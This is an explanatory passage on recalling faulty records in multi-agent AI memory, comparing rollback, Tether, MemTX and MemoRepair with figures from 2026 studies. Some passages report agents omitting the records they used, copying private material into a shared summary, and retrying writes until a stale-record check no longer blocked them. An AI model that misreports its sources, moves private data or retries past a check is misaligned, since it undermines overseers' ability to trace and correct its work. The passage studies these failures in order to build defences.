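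The company could instead ask each agent to name the records it used, but agents leave some out. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested shared memory with a group of tasks in which an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine memory systems failed every one of these tasks with all five models. The researchers' own system would have blocked the copy if the agent had named the private record as its source, but the agent didn't.

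A system can also find the inputs that appear to have shaped an answer, then have the model answer again with only those inputs in its context. Costa and colleagues cite work in which the second answer was about as useful as the first. The log for the second answer is also more reliable, because the omitted records could have influenced that answer only through the selection. This method requires extra computation for every answer, and the selection may leave out something the agent needed.

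An easier precaution is to give agents less to read. An agent that receives one invoice and one order form has only two documents to log.

### Tracing, sparing and replaying

A company can begin a recall once it has a log. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested dependency-guided rollback, a method that starts with a failed task and a list of records that someone has already identified as faulty.

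Software first turns the log into a graph. The graph contains the user's requests, the memory records and each step the agent took: its claims, plans, tool calls, results and answers. A link runs from each item to the steps that cited it and the records made from it. Following the links forward from a faulty record leads to everything it may have affected. Steps that merely came later have no link to the record, so the recall leaves them out.

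The method then keeps any affected claim or plan that also cites a source outside the affected part of the graph, such as a separate tool result. Other affected items don't count as sources, and neither does the user's request, which starts the work but doesn't confirm anything. This is a looser form of Doyle's rule, because one sound source is enough even if it supports only part of the item. For example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget is kept if the source confirms only the destination. At the furniture company, a plan to order stock that cited the wrong price and the correct delivery address would also be kept.

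Finally, the method deletes the faulty records, repeats only the affected steps that lead to the final answer, and reuses the unaffected results.

Wang, Yu and colleagues planted faults in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. Their method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of them, 12 tasks more than the best alternative (77.3%), in which a language model planned the repair. The method also needed 41.8% fewer model calls and kept every sound record.

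The repairs were less durable, though. For each corrected task, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The table includes the share of all tasks that were right both times, calculated from the other two percentages.

| Method | Right after repair | Of these, wrong when repeated | Right both times | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
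| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, repeating most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| Language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Clearing the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |

By this measure, the language model's plans did better than selective replay. Repeating most of the steps did better than both, but at four times the cost of selective replay. Most of the relapses came from outdated records that should already have been replaced. A company that needs one answer quickly might choose selective replay, but one that will keep using the memory should probably use the wider repair.

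The test also provides little evidence about recalling derived records. The method checked 143 of them for possible withdrawal, found support for 141, and withdrew none. Without the sparing rule, the share of correct answers rose slightly, to 88.0%, but the method lost 1.4% of the sound records.

### When to withdraw a record

Other systems differ mainly in when they intervene. MemTX acts before agents rely on a record. Each new record starts as a draft, which other agents normally can't see until it passes checks on its evidence, its dates, any conflict with existing records and the state of its sources. While a draft is pending, the system blocks actions that can't be undone. In the researchers' example, a support agent notes that a customer's order qualifies for a refund, and the system holds the refund until the note passes or the agent drops the note.

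If a record later proves wrong, MemTX follows its links to the items derived from it, revoking beliefs and withholding summaries and profiles until someone can rebuild them from sound sources. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of the nine systems that prevented every wrong refund with all five models. But the tests with models used a weaker form of its block on actions, which checked only for pending drafts. Even the strict form requires only one fully checked record in the store, which need not be one the action relies on. A checked delivery address could therefore allow a payment based on the wrong price.

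*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, which acts when an agent reads the memory and deals with records that were true when written. For example, an agent might check a piece of software and record that it passed. Weeks later, the owner of the key that signed one of the software's components revokes that key. The revocation notice names only the key, so a search for the software returns the old result and nothing about the key.

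Tether saves each result with the exact versions of everything it depends on. Whenever an agent reads a result, Tether follows those links through the whole store and shows the result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed. Tether recomputes this status at each reading, so a result can count again once everything it depends on holds. In long simulated chats, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, compared with 0.3% for agents with Tether. Agents with Tether also made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding every saved result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

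Those results depend on whether users mentioned a dependency in the same conversation as the check. Tether recorded 99.8% of the links when they did, but the share of failed items that agents published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the two came up in separate conversations.

MemoRepair (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) acts after someone has found the fault. It first withdraws everything derived from the faulty record, before determining what can be saved. It then rebuilds items from sound sources and returns each one to use only if it passes its tests and the items it depends on have also returned. With a complete log, no affected item stayed in use, whereas six ordinary memory systems left between 70% and 94% of affected items available to agents.

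MemoRepair restored between 5% and 45% of the withdrawn items it classified as repairable, depending on the data and the kind of change. It restored the smallest share when the source had been deleted from a store of long task histories, because most of the derived records there could not be rebuilt without the source. The furniture company would be in a better position, since it still has the invoice and can recalculate the budget.

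Repairs took about half as long when affected items were not withdrawn first, but agents could then use all of those items until the repair was finished. The extra time for withdrawal seems justified for prices that feed into orders.

Few systems can do any of this. In June 2026, Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. They had deliberately looked for such work, so the shortage is unlikely to be a result of how they searched.

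### Orders, payments and letters

Ding and colleagues' count of 27 combines correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished job and undoing something that has already happened outside the system. They consider the last the rarest, although it matters most.

The company can delete a wrong budget, but it can't undo a letter that the bank has already read. It can only compensate for such actions, by sending a correction, cancelling the order or returning the chairs at its own expense. MemTX records actions that it can't reverse as "leaked", which at least gives someone a list to work through. For other actions, it records that compensation is due but doesn't carry it out.

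Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. An order may be free to cancel until the supplier loads the lorry, and Li and colleagues note that a refund becomes final once it settles. MemTX gives each tool a fixed classification, so it misses these changes.

Replay is also risky because it can repeat an action. If the repair reruns the step that ordered the chairs, the company may receive two deliveries. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore require a tool that can be reset, ignores duplicate requests or has a matching action to cancel the first. A company without such tools should let the repair draft the new order and have an employee deal with the old order before sending the new one.

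### Recall with an incomplete log

All these methods need the links between records, and real logs have gaps. Suppose the log contains each link in the R = 2 example with probability 0.9. The company can trace an agent affected in round n only if the log contains every link on the path from the original error, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Round | Newly affected agents | Chance that the whole path is in the log | Agents traced, on average |
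|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 81% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 73% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 66% | 10.5 |
| Total | 31 | – | 22.4 |

A log that contains 90% of the links therefore leads to only about 22 of the 31 affected agents. The most recently affected agents are the hardest to trace, and other agents are about to read their outputs. Even if the log contained 99% of the links, about one affected agent would be missed on average, and a single agent was enough to start the spread.

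Zhao and colleagues measured the same effect. When they removed 1% of the links from their log, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to the 17% and 62% that the calculation gives for items 19 links away from the source, so recalling items at the end of long chains of derivation requires an almost complete log.

A missing link can also cause errors under the rule that spares records with independent support. If the log doesn't connect a copy of the €1,450 figure with the misread invoice, the copy looks like a separate source, and the recall may keep a wrong budget because the budget cites that copy.

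Agents that the recall misses can restart the spread. In the example, about 5.5 of the 16 newest agents are untraced. At R = 2, they affect 11 more agents in the next round and 22 in the round after. Adding the roughly 8.6 agents that the recall missed gives about 42 affected agents two rounds later, more than before the recall. These may include agents that the company has already corrected, because nothing stops a corrected agent from reading the wrong figure again.

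A recall therefore needs a block that keeps the error from coming back. If the block stops 60% of new adoptions, R falls to 0.8, as with a quarantine check, and the untraced agents affect about 22 others before the error dies out. If it stops 80%, R falls to 0.4 and they affect fewer than four. Reaching 80% should be easier than in an ordinary quarantine because the company now knows both the wrong figure and the correct one, though reworded versions of the error will still be hard to recognise.

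The company could also use the log of every reading to identify work that may contain the error. It would hold back the work of all 341 agents, as MemoRepair does with derived records, and release each item after checking it against the invoice. At two minutes per agent, the checks would take more than 11 hours, so this makes sense for payments and large orders but hardly for meeting notes.

The block has to apply to the claim itself, not just to one attempt to save it. In some MemTX tests, the system correctly rejected an outdated record because a newer one had arrived while the agent was working. The agent then tried again, and because this second attempt started after the newer record arrived, it no longer counted as late. The system checked only the authority of its source. With three of the five models, such retries defeated this protection in all nine memory systems.

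The block also has to outlast the recall, in case another agent misreads the invoice, but it should let through a real bill for €1,450.
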